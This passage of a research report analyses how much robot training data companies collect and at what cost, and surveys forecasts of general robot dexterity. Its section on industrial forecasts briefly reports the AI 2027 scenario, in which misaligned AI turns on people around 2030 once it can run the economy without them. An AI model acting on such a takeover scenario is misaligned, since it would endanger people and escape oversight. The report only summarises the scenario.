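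### Dataset sizes by type

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh et al., 2026) released ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation dataset. It holds 134,806 demonstrations, averaging 95 seconds each, of two-armed robots performing 195 tasks. The table compares it with other collections. It gives no total because an hour of teleoperation includes the exact commands the robot received, and an hour of egocentric video doesn't.

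| Type | Collection | Published | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | DROID (open) | 2024 | 350 |
| Teleoperation | ABC-130K (open) | June 2026 | 3,553 |
| Teleoperation | Xiaomi's own robots | July 2026 | over 7,200 |
| Handheld or wearable devices | Generalist AI | November 2025 | 270,000 |
| Handheld or wearable devices | Generalist AI | April 2026 | over 500,000 |
| Handheld or wearable devices | Xiaomi | July 2026 | over 100,000 |
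| Egocentric video | EgoScale | February 2026 | 20,854 |
| Egocentric video | Dyna Robotics | August 2026 | over 1,000,000 |

Open teleoperation data grew tenfold in about two years, from DROID to ABC-130K. Private collections are larger. Allshire and colleagues did much of their development on an internal set of 7,000 hours, twice what they released. Pooling datasets doesn't help much. *MM-ABC* (2026) combined 12 datasets from 17 types of robot and had 5,166 hours left after cleaning, about what Generalist AI collects in four days.

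Xiaomi's robot data seems to have grown much faster. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (February 2026) lists 338 and 400 hours of the company's own recordings for two tasks. Five months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* lists about ten times as much. But the later figure covers many more tasks, and publication dates don't show when Xiaomi recorded the data.

Video collections vary the most in size. Yan's *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* lists several, from Apple's EgoDex, with 829 hours, to Build AI's Egocentric-100K, with 100,000. Egocentric-100K came from 14,228 industrial workers, who contributed about seven hours each on average, so a company can build a large collection quickly by recruiting many people for a short time. It can also collect existing video. According to *HumanScale*, the HumanNet dataset has a million hours of human activity, of which over 800,000 are egocentric.

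### Whether collection is accelerating

The two totals from Generalist AI don't by themselves show the acceleration that the company described in November 2025. It announced GEN-1 on 2 April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), about 22 weeks after it published the first total, so the average was

$$\frac{500{,}000-270{,}000}{22}\approx 10{,}500\text{ hours a week},$$

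barely above the rate it was already reporting.

The totals don't rule out acceleration either, because "over half a million" is imprecise. If the weekly rate had climbed steadily from 10,000 to 15,000 hours, the total in April would have been 545,000, which the company could have described in the same words. In August, CzechCrunch still reported over half a million hours. At 10,000 a week, the collection should have reached nearly 700,000 by then, but the article may have repeated the April figure.

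There is better evidence that the supply of video can grow quickly. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that the data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. That is over three times Generalist AI's rate, and it averages only about 40 hours per person.

Memories.ai, another data company, claims much more. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's network recorded over a million hours in its first month of beta testing and aims to pass 10 million by March 2027. To reach that target from November, it would have to average about 2 million hours a month. At Micro1's monthly rate of 40 hours per person, that would take some 50,000 people. Even at $3 an hour, about the lowest wage that press reports give for this work, 10 million hours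 would cost $30 million. Memories.ai has raised $16 million, so it would need customers to pay for much of the footage as it comes in.

The Chinese retailer JD.com has a plan on the same scale, with targets of 5 million hours of video within a year and over 10 million within two, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*. JD.com expects 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers to take part, so each would need to contribute only about 17 hours to meet the two-year target. Rest of World interviewed a woman in Shandong province who films herself doing chores for six hours a day, which would take her past 17 hours on the third day. If even a tenth of the planned workforce takes part regularly, the target is realistic.

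Ten million hours of video by 2028 is likely, probably at more than one company. Each further doubling will take longer unless the rate of collection keeps rising. At a million hours a month, going from 10 to 20 million takes ten months, and from 100 to 200 million takes more than eight years.

### A cost model

The cost of a usable hour depends on more than the wage, since people spend part of their time setting up, and companies reject some of what they record. A simple model is

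$$C=\frac{p\,w+e}{r\,a}+\ell,$$

where $p$ is the number of people needed to make a recording, $w$ their hourly pay, $e$ the cost of equipment per working hour, $r$ the share of working time that produces a recording, $a$ the share of recordings that the company accepts, and $\ell$ the cost of labelling and checking each usable hour.

The best measurement of $r$ comes from *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026). Its teleoperation set-up needed two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, or 28 minutes per hour of robot time. One person filming their own hands produced about 45 minutes per hour. LatestLY's *A Camera on the Forehead for USD 3 an Hour* gives a similar rate for a studio worker in India, who records about 90 four-minute videos a day. That is six hours of footage, or 45 minutes per hour over an eight-hour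 day.

The main source on the cost of American teleoperation is a vendor, Robotics Center, whose figures may suit its own business. Its *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* estimates that a trained operator costs $25 to $50 an hour, that a senior engineer to supervise and review adds $60 to $100 an hour, and that 20% to 30% of recordings will be discarded. *HumanScale* gives a price of about $20,000 for a low-cost station, the ALOHA platform, while *AoE* (2026), a study of ways to collect data, puts a station at over $50,000. A $50,000 station that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $8.30 per hour.

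China's teleoperation centres have much cheaper labour. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* describes a Beijing centre where each robot has one dedicated trainer. Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, interviewed a full-time collector who usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or about $5.50 an hour. The collector films himself instead of steering a robot, but an operator's pay is probably similar. Emirates 24/7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* reports that a centre in Wuhan bought dozens of robots at 350,000 yuan each. Spread over three years of single shifts, that price comes to $8.60 an hour for each robot, which is more than its operator costs.

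People who collect data with handheld grippers earn around 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, according to The Standard, and *AoE* puts the cost of the equipment at $300 to $800 per person. For video, *AoE* needs less than $20 of equipment if people use their own phones. Pay for recording video is about $3 an hour in India, according to LatestLY, while the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) describes a worker who gets $80 for two hours of footage. Yang quotes the founder of the data company Objectways as saying that only about half of submitted footage is usable. Ma and colleagues kept a similar share when they filtered video for Open-HumanWAM.

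The table is based on the assumptions that gripper recordings have the same yield as video, that personal equipment lasts 1,000 hours, and that someone spends half an hour checking each usable hour of data. The checker earns $80 an hour for checking American teleoperation and $6 an hour for everything else.

| Method | Pay per working hour | Equipment per working hour | Usable share of working time | Cost per usable hour | Cost of 10 million hours |
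|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, US | $80 (two people) | $8.30 | 35% | $290 | $2.9 billion |
| Teleoperation, China | $5.50 | $8.60 | 35% | $43 | $430 million |
| Handheld gripper, China | $3 | $0.55 | 37.5% | $12 | $120 million |
| Video, India | $3 | $0.02 | 37.5% | $11 | $110 million |
| Video, Los Angeles | $40 (per hour of footage) | $0.02 | 50% | $83 | $830 million |

These figures cover only the cost of collection. A buyer would also pay for rent, recruitment, shipping, computing and the vendor's profit. The figures also depend on assumptions about staffing and bad recordings. With one operator per station, American teleoperation would cost about $180 an hour. If the 14 minutes per person-hour already excluded bad recordings, the two-person figure would be about $230.

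Location affects the cost of data about as much as method does. American teleoperation costs nearly seven times as much as Chinese teleoperation, and video from Los Angeles costs more than either robot or gripper data from China. The gripper adds less than $2 to the cost of a usable hour, so video's advantage over grippers is mostly that a company can recruit anyone with a phone, without shipping them a device.

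Cost per hour also understates video's advantage, because people work faster with their own hands than by teleoperation. In the Virtual Try-On study, a person-hour yielded 214 attempts at a task on video and 38 by teleoperation. An attempt costs about $1.80 when teleoperated in the United States and 4 cents when filmed in India. Video is the better purchase only if it replaces enough robot data, and estimates of how much it replaces vary widely.

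### What companies can afford

A large industry can afford the amounts in the table. Investors put over $6 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, and developers were spending more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to April 2026 reporting by MIT Technology Review cited in The Insider's *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*. Under the model above, $100 million buys about 340,000 hours of American teleoperation or 9 million hours of Indian video. A hundred million hours of video would cost $1.1 billion, which is a lot for a startup but not for Tesla or Google.

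A billion hours would be much harder to pay for. An executive at Micro1 told Yang that robots "need probably billions of hours" of video, though his company sells it. One billion hours would cost about $11 billion and take about 1.3 million people working full-time for a year. Yang cites market estimates that the entire data collection and labelling industry will grow by about 30% a year, reaching at least $10 billion by 2030. At that rate, spending doubles roughly every two years and eight months. The supply of new data would double no faster unless hours get cheaper or robot data takes a larger share of the market.

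An hour of training data might not get cheaper, because suppliers collect the easiest hours first. The chief executive of Memories.ai told Shao that customers increasingly want more kinds of workplaces, tasks and camera angles, and Lin and colleagues found that such variety is valuable. But a kitchen is much easier to film than an operating theatre or a construction site. A data supplier in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan told Rest of World that some factory owners are reluctant to take part because they worry it would slow their workers down. Some buyers also want footage from American homes, and Objectways says wages in the US can be three times those in India or Vietnam.

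Labelling is less likely to slow growth. Xiaomi's software captioned about 300 hours of recordings every hour, so it could caption 10 million hours in under four years on the same computers, or in a few months on ten or twenty times as many. The captions were good enough for pretraining, but people still divided the robot videos into clips for post-training. *FineART* (2026) relied more heavily on people. After teleoperators recorded its 1,718 hours, one independent team labelled every step and another checked a sample. An NVIDIA engineer told Shao that human review remains essential when hands make subtle movements or objects are partly hidden, as often happens in the dexterous work that is hardest for robots.

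### What China's teleoperation centres could produce

China is the only country building teleoperation capacity on a large scale, and counts of its centres keep rising. The Standard reports at least 30 data-collection facilities by the end of 2025, and the Los Angeles Times reports more than 40 state-owned centres by March 2026. Yang reports plans for at least 60. Local governments help pay for the centres, whereas venture capital funds most of the American industry (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

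If 60 centres each ran 50 robots for a single shift, with the usable share from the cost model, they would record

$$60\times 50\times 2{,}000\times 0.35 = 2.1\text{ million usable hours a year},$$

which is about 600 times the size of ABC-130K. Longer shifts would increase this. China Daily (2026) describes a planned facility in Fujian where robots would work 24 hours a day. Running all year, a robot would work more than four times as many hours as on a single shift, which would cut the cost of a usable hour from $43 to about $24, provided that it still lasted three years. The company expects each such robot to need about three technical staff as well, and neither figure includes their pay.

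JD.com wants 1 million hours of data from robots, in addition to its video. By the same arithmetic, about 700 robots could collect that in two years. So a million hours of teleoperation is feasible, and it would be roughly 140 times what Xiaomi used in post-training.

The value of this data is much less certain than its quantity. Emirates 24/7 reports that leading researchers, and even engineers who work on data collection, are unsure that the centres will produce the hoped-for advances. So far, the centres have most clearly benefited robot makers, who can sell to them while other demand is still developing. The centres also use staged scenes. Fifty robots wiping tables in the same mock kitchen would add many hours of data but few new places or objects, and Lin and colleagues found that repeated demonstrations soon stop helping.

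### Data from robots at work

A robot that earns its keep can record data for almost nothing. The useful hours that a fleet records in a year are

$$H = N\,h\,s,$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $h$ the hours each one works and $s$ the share of those hours that helps training. Working 3,000 hours a year, or a little over eight hours a day, 100,000 robots would record 300 million hours. No plan for paid recording comes close to that. It would take less than three years to match the 877 million hours implied by Goldberg's estimate for vision-language models.

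A fair number of robots already exist. The Standard reports that China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. But the general manager of the Beijing centre told the newspaper that fewer than 5% of them can do practical tasks on a production line, mainly because good training data is scarce. He runs a business that supplies such data, so he may overstate how much the shortage matters, but other sources agree that few of these robots do real work. An analyst told Yang that buyers have mostly wanted China's mass-produced humanoids for training and research, and Fortune (2026) reports that some experts think demand lags behind production capacity.

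| Fleet | Robots | Hours recorded per year | Useful hours if $s$ = 10% | Useful hours if $s$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of China's shipments, first half of 2026 | 1,150 | 3.5 million | 350,000 | 35,000 |
| All of those shipments | 23,000 | 69 million | 6.9 million | 690,000 |
| A future fleet | 100,000 | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |

The first row is an upper limit for humanoids from those shipments, because a robot that can do factory work may not be put to work. At 2,300 capable robots a year, building a fleet of 100,000 would take over 40 years. If annual production of capable robots doubled every year, the fleet would pass 100,000 in the sixth year. Other robots can also supply data. Dyna's robot arms already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, and Ambi's parcel sorters had recorded about 193,000 hours by 2025.

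The useful share of the data is the least certain number in the model. Construction Physics calls real-world data "extremely repetitive", so the useful share could be very small. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds makes 900,000 folds in a year of 3,000 hours. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, scores levelled off after about 50 demonstrations per place, which this robot would complete in ten minutes. If 100,000 robots each did one such job in one place, and only each robot's first 50 folds were useful, the year's 300 million hours would contain about 17,000 useful hours, fewer than EgoScale had.

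Later folds are still useful as training data because they include rare events. A robot that fails on 1% of 900,000 folds a year produces 9,000 failures, and each one shows a situation that the policy can't yet handle. Physical Intelligence's practice method uses this kind of data, and a company could save storage by keeping mostly the failures and near misses. A fleet should therefore be very good at making robots more reliable at jobs they already have, but it will do much less to teach them the new jobs that general dexterity mostly requires.

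An hour of data from a slow robot also contains fewer completed tasks. Rest of World describes a humanoid from the Chinese company X Square Robot that took about an hour to fold three pieces of clothing in a customer's flat. A person would fold dozens in that time.

The same visit shows one way around the problem that robots need data to become useful but have to be useful before anyone deploys them. The customer paid 149 yuan ($22) for three hours, and a human housekeeper came along and did most of the chores. In effect, the housekeeper made the service worth buying while the robot collected data from a real home. This can work on a small scale, but every robot-hour also requires an hour of a housekeeper's time, so the fleet can't grow faster than the staff.

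Otherwise, robots have to be good enough to sell. Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that humanoids complete their tasks 99.9% of the time in controlled settings such as factories, but that robots fold T-shirts successfully only 70% to 80% of the time, a rate his industry partners won't accept. If customers want 99%, developers will get fleet data for a job only after they have solved most of it by other means. Buying robots just to record them would be a poor substitute. At the price the Wuhan centre paid, a robot that works 9,000 hours over three years costs $57 per useful hour, excluding upkeep, if 10% of those hours are useful. That is about five times the cost of gripper data.

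### Simulation as a substitute

The supply of simulated hours is hardly limited. Construction Physics notes that OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience. That is 114 million hours, over a hundred times Dyna's collection, for one hand and one object, which is a good reason not to count simulated hours alongside real ones.

The Allen Institute for AI spread its 5,704 simulated hours much more widely, across 94,200 environments with less than four minutes in each, while DROID's 50 collectors reached 564 scenes in a year. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the institute's project, told Understanding AI that his group was betting that variety would overcome the differences between simulation and reality. This worked for rigid objects, which modern simulators reproduce well enough. The researchers think better simulators may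 extend the approach to the cloth, food and tight insertions they left out.

Simulation can also multiply a single human recording. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) starts from one video of a person doing a task and a scan of the scene, which take about a minute to capture. After about 25 minutes of preparation, its software generates 2,000 simulated demonstrations in about two hours on one graphics chip, or 3.6 seconds each. A teleoperator needs 48 seconds for each demonstration, including resetting the scene, so would make about 150 in two hours. Adding chips speeds up the simulation without requiring more people. But all 2,000 demonstrations come from one person's way of doing the task, so they vary more in objects and positions than in technique.

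Deepak Pathak of Skild is more optimistic about simulation than most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI. He argues that a model trained on a wide enough range of simulated surroundings and robot bodies will treat the real world as one more variation. His best evidence is a model that trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation and could still control a four-legged robot after engineers had sawn its legs in half. But the task was walking, which simulators model accurately. Skild's S1, released in August 2026, can pick up new tasks from people, though that doesn't show how much of its skill came from simulation. The best test of his view would be whether a policy trained almost entirely in simulation can fold laundry or insert a charger on a real robot.

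Simulated practice also works better after human examples. In a 2017 experiment described by Understanding AI, a simulated robot hand never learned to hammer a nail when it was rewarded only for finishing. When it was rewarded for each step, it learned in 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. Simulation may therefore make human recordings more valuable before it replaces any of them.

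Simulation can ease a separate bottleneck, the time it takes to test policies on real robots. Allshire and colleagues released 400 hours of teleoperation in a simulator along with ABC-130K. Adding this data to training made scores in simulation track real-world scores closely enough for researchers to compare designs and discard the weaker ones before using a robot.

If simulators become good at modeling cloth and food, companies may regret buying so much video. Puneet Jindal, whose company Labellerr AI collects footage in Indian factories, told Yang that human data is an obvious priority for the next three years. But he thinks the boom may not last, since that footage could improve simulators, and other software might turn ordinary online video into first-person recordings. He said even robotics labs don't know what data they will need in 12 months, which makes it risky to commit to years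 of collecting any one kind.

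## Published forecasts of general dexterity

Many people have forecast when robots will be able to do certain things, even though robotics labs may not know what data they will need in 12 months. The forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different events. For example, a robot could run a household without being able to repair a pump, and factories could build robots even if no machine could peel an orange.

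### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give only the earliest year something could happen, which makes them easy to get right, because they hold even if it never happens. His prediction about robot hands is easier to get wrong because it also gives a latest year.

| Event | Brooks's prediction in 2018 | Position in mid-2026 |
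|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 ("I hope!") | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No demonstration |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
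| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |

The positions come from Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), where he marked both of his 2028 predictions as correct 18 months early because he saw no real progress towards either. He judges his own predictions, but these two were easy to judge. They are limited evidence about dexterity, since the parcel robot would also have to climb steps and the care robot would also have to support a person's weight.

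Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles. He writes that progress on jointed hands has been very slow and that learning methods haven't sped it up. He also reviews a prediction from March 2025: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

Brooks's ten-year prediction allows for a lot of progress, even though it sounds like a flat rejection of the scaling case. He says deployed dexterity may improve markedly in that time and still be pathetic. He gives no test for "pathetic", so robots could be doing a good deal of paid work in 2035 without proving him wrong. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he also says that his predictions don't cover anything after the ten years. They are therefore compatible with his older hope of dexterous hands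 by 2040, though that would leave little time after the prediction period ends.

### Household robots by about 2030

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects much faster progress. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that five years was "a good median" for a robot that could run a house as well as a human housekeeper, which gives a median date of 2030. In his example, the owner would ask for dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and the robot would keep doing these tasks for six months or a year.

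Levine's estimate of five years is less precise than it looks. He first said only that it would take less than ten years. Patel then said he would narrow the range by binary search and suggested more than five, and Levine answered five.

Patel inferred that such a robot could also do most blue-collar work. Levine didn't accept this, and said he didn't know enough about physical labour to estimate what share robots could do. He expects robots to take on larger jobs gradually, from making coffee to running the coffee shop, just as coding assistants progressed from completing a function to writing larger pieces of software. His 2030 forecast is therefore not a forecast of general dexterity, although a robot would need a lot of dexterity to be a good housekeeper.

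Levine also hoped that within one or two years, by September 2027 at the latest, a robot would be doing a job people wanted done. Physical Intelligence's work on factory boxes and at a chocolate factory suggests that this modest forecast is on track.

Some company heads are far more optimistic. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, or roughly 13 million homes. In October 2025, the 23 forecasters on Metaculus's question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected about 3.5 million sales worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. Reaching either number would not be strong evidence of the robots' own skill, because Brooks notes that the companies' current plans for customers' homes all involve a person steering the robot remotely.

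Forecasting platforms come closer to naming an ability. In October 2025, Metaculus showed these estimates:

| Event | Central estimate | Range shown |
|---|---|---|
| Robot matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | March 2027 | April 2025 to January 2030 |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | April 2029 to June 2038 |
| Robot that can change a diaper | July 2041 | Not shown |

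The forecasts put one household task nine years after a general household robot, which seems odd. One explanation is that a robot could count as reliable and general even if people wouldn't trust it with a baby. Different people also answered different questions, and only 53 forecast the household robot. If those 53 did mean to exclude the most delicate jobs, they would themselves consider 2032 too early for general dexterity.

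Traders on the platform Manifold were a little more optimistic. The market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 67% in January 2025 and had fallen to 49% by December, which still implies a median close to Levine's.

Forecasts for a cheaper, less capable robot have moved the other way. Metaculus has a question on whether a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. The probability rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The two changes don't conflict, because a robot could meet that description without handling plates reliably. They also barely overlap in time, and traders may have become more hopeful about reliable robots since December.

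These forecasts come from small groups of volunteers, not from surveys of people who study manual work. They are useful mainly because they are about a specific event and will eventually turn out right or wrong.

### Demonstrations arrive early and products late

A few expectations can already be checked against results. In 2025, Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quoted on towels, published a set of manipulation challenges that he judged to be beyond the robots of the time. They include rolling matched socks, opening a dog-waste bag by sliding it between the fingertips, and peeling an orange without tools, according to IEEE Spectrum. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, a LessWrong post, reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set a harder list, which nobody has completed.

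Tesla's production forecast, by contrast, was too optimistic. Tesla promised 10,000 humanoids for 2025, but according to the same post they never arrived. Metaculus forecasters were already sceptical that October, giving Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027 and estimating that sales to American consumers would begin in May 2029.

These cases don't establish a track record, but they show that one forecaster can underestimate what robots will soon do on video while another overestimates how soon they will be products. A demonstration needs only one success in a place the company chose, while an employer needs thousands. Rapid progress through Holson's list is therefore a reason to expect more demonstrations soon, but a much weaker reason to expect general dexterity by 2030.

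### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a long wait between demonstration and product. Google started its project in 2009. Sixteen years later its successor, Waymo, was operating in five major US cities, and Brooks expects it to reach ten by the end of 2026. Patel raised the concern with Levine that an impressive household robot might arrive in five years but a dependable one might take another ten.

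Driving should have been easier to automate than general dexterity. A car has one job, which it does mostly by steering, accelerating and braking to avoid contact with other objects, and ordinary drivers can record data on trips they were already making. A robot with general dexterity has to do thousands of jobs that require contact with objects, and companies have to pay for most of the data. If cars needed 16 years with those advantages, five years for a housekeeping robot looks very short. Levine agrees that manipulation is in some ways a much harder problem than driving.

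Waymo's cars also still need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights but sometimes asked staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked streets. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open, and that it pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents. In another post, he argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

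Taken literally, the comparison implies that if $\pi_0$'s laundry folding in 2024 corresponds to Google's first self-driving cars in 2009, robots would reach Waymo's 2025 position in 2040, offering a useful service in a handful of cities with people on call to help. The choice of 2024 is arbitrary, since researchers were training robot arms on large datasets well before then, and an earlier start would give an earlier date.

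Robots differ from self-driving cars mainly in how much harm a mistake can do. Levine points out that nobody lets a child learn to drive alone, but most parents would let one wash the dishes. A robot that fumbles a T-shirt can pick it up, finish the job and use the episode for training, while a car may be unable to recover from a mistake. Robot companies can therefore start with a narrow job in which mistakes do little harm, and collect data from it much sooner than car companies could.

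Levine also argues that machines now perceive the world much better than in 2009 and have some common sense. For example, a language model can predict what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign. He says this makes 2025 a better starting year than 2009, but does not claim that manipulation is easier than driving.

His reply is convincing for laundry and cardboard boxes, but not for lifting someone out of bed or wiring a fuse box, where a mistake can be as serious as a car crash. General dexterity includes some tasks like these. Customers also demand reliability even when mistakes do little harm. The difference between robots and cars is a good reason to expect robots in simple jobs sooner than the history of cars suggests, but a much weaker reason to expect robots that can do most jobs sooner.

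### How much dexterity robots need to build more robots

Other forecasts concern what happens once machines can do the work of industry. One is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases: first AI systems that direct human workers, then robots and factories that can reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision.

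The first phase needs no robot dexterity because people do the physical work. An AI system that can explain a repair step by step could make an inexperienced worker productive quite quickly. The next phase requires skilled robots, so in this account robot dexterity is a condition for self-reproducing industry and has no separate forecast date.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, although the first doubling of overall production would take several years. The calculation doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, and Binder says nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or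 2050.

Binder assumes that AGI could operate robots and that existing hardware is good enough for most purposes. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* examines that assumption task by task for an economy devoted to producing more machines. The calculation excludes waiters and babysitters, and construction and heavy industry dominate it. More than half of the remaining work is unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, 8% is inspecting and measuring, and 33% requires movement and manual skill.

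Half of that manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair. The factory half is the easiest because engineers can arrange the building to suit the machines. They can mount a screwdriver on an arm instead of having a robot hand hold it, and an automatic station can detect a crossed thread from the torque. Parts can have pins that guide them into alignment. Grippers would mostly feed and position parts, and according to the post, teleoperation has already shown that robot hardware can do that. RoboDojo's expert teleoperators showed the same for tabletop tasks.

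Repair is harder, because each breakdown is different and the broken part may be in a cramped space. The post estimates that today's robots, even with AGI, couldn't do a few percent of the tasks, such as routing floppy cables and fastening things inside cabinets by feel. It argues that Brooks's objection about touch matters little for the rest, since people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld. This is only an informed guess. The post doesn't grade the construction tasks one by one, and the comparison with prosthesis users depends on the assumption of AGI, because a person with a hook still has a human brain.

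It's possible to work out roughly how much dexterity matters here. If people still have to do a share $s$ of the work, and workers whose jobs disappear can all move into it, output can grow by a factor of $1/s$ before labour runs short. Binder uses this reasoning for the case where one task in 20 stays human. Applying it to the post's percentages gives the other rows:

| Manual work that robots can do | Share of work left for people | Possible growth before labour runs short |
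|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 3 times |
| Factory work | 16.5% | 6 times |
| Factory and outdoor work | 6% | 17 times |
| All but Binder's one task in 20 | 5% | 20 times |

With AGI, industrial output could triple before robots had any manual skill, and robots competent only in factories would then double it. The actual gains would be smaller, because an office worker can't become a pipefitter overnight, even with expert instructions. Still, robots could do most of the work of building more robots well before they had general dexterity.

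Robot speed matters more than the model implies. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At a tenth of human speed, payback would take more than a year. X Square Robot's humanoid was probably even slower than that at folding laundry.

Household skill is a different target from blue-collar skill. Nobody will rebuild a home around a robot, so a robot housekeeper has to deal with stairs, clutter and soft objects wherever they are, but it may never need to bolt a steel beam. A forecast for one kind of work therefore can't be used as a forecast for the other, and Patel overlooks this difference when extending a forecast about housework to most blue-collar work.

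The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has the earliest industrial date. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that misaligned AI could turn on people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That requires robots that can run and repair heavy industry within four years. The 2030 date is an early possibility, not the team's central estimate. By publication, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the preceding explosion in AI capabilities from 2027 to 2028. He expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories.

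In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagree about whether better software would be enough. Lee thinks AI might have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but too few robot bodies to use them. Cotra thinks humanoids aren't useful now mainly because they are poorly controlled, and that growing production would supply enough bodies within that time. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots can already do most manual tasks, so its production estimates don't show when they will be able to.

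### What the dates are based on

| Forecast | Method | Use of data-scaling results |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, dexterous hands by 2040 | Judgement | None |
| Brooks, still "pathetic" beyond 2036 | Judgement | Rejects their relevance, because the data lacks touch |
| Levine, housekeeper by 2030 | Judgement and analogy with coding assistants | Expects working robots to improve from their own data, but fits no curve |
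| Patel's worry, perhaps ten years longer | Analogy with self-driving cars | None |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Pooled judgement | Informal at most |
| Binder, output doubling yearly after AGI | Economic modelling | None |
| *AI 2027*, self-sufficient AI as early as 2030 | Scenario based on AI progress | None for robots |

None of these forecasts extrapolates a robot data curve to a date. The closest is a comment on Metaculus's page for the $20,000 robot, which lists faster imitation learning from shared motion datasets among its reasons for optimism. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data, simulation and a better understanding of the physical world, but its key takeaway gives no year.

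The economic models and *AI 2027* would hardly change if Xiaomi's exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.3, because in those forecasts general AI solves robot control. Auriga's results in simulation offer some support for that route. Levine's forecast depends much more on the exponent, because it requires recordings from working robots to be varied enough to teach them new jobs.

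## How projected dates change with the scaling assumptions

Projecting a date from a robot data curve requires an estimate of how much more data a task needs and a growth rate for that data. Generalist AI already uses GEN-0's scaling law to make the first estimate for customers' tasks. The years below illustrate how much each assumption matters and are not forecasts. The curve behind them comes from four household jobs, which are a long way from general dexterity.

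### From a failure rate to a number of years

If failures follow a power law, the hours of data needed to reach a target failure rate $F^*$ are

$$D^* = D_0\left(\frac{F_0}{F^*}\right)^{1/a},$$

where $F_0$ is the failure rate measured at $D_0$ hours and $a$ is the size of the exponent. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, robots failed 25% of the time after pretraining on 20,000 hours, and the exponent estimated earlier from those trials is 0.304 to three decimal places. Cutting failures to 5% then takes about 4 million hours, and cutting them to 1% takes about 800 million.

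Meanwhile, the supply of data grows and methods improve. Suppose the data doubles every $T_d$ years and better methods halve the amount needed every $T_e$ years. After $t$ years, a company that started with $D_{now}$ hours has $D_{now}2^{t/T_d}$ and needs only $D^*2^{-t/T_e}$. It has enough when

$$t=\frac{\log_2(D^*/D_{now})}{1/T_d+1/T_e}.$$

Generalist AI reported having 500,000 hours of data in April 2026. Reaching a 5% failure rate from there would take 3.0 doublings, and reaching 1% would take 10.6. The table gives the years from April 2026.

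| Data doubles every | 5% failure, fixed methods | 5% failure, data needed halves yearly | 1% failure, fixed methods | 1% failure, data needed halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
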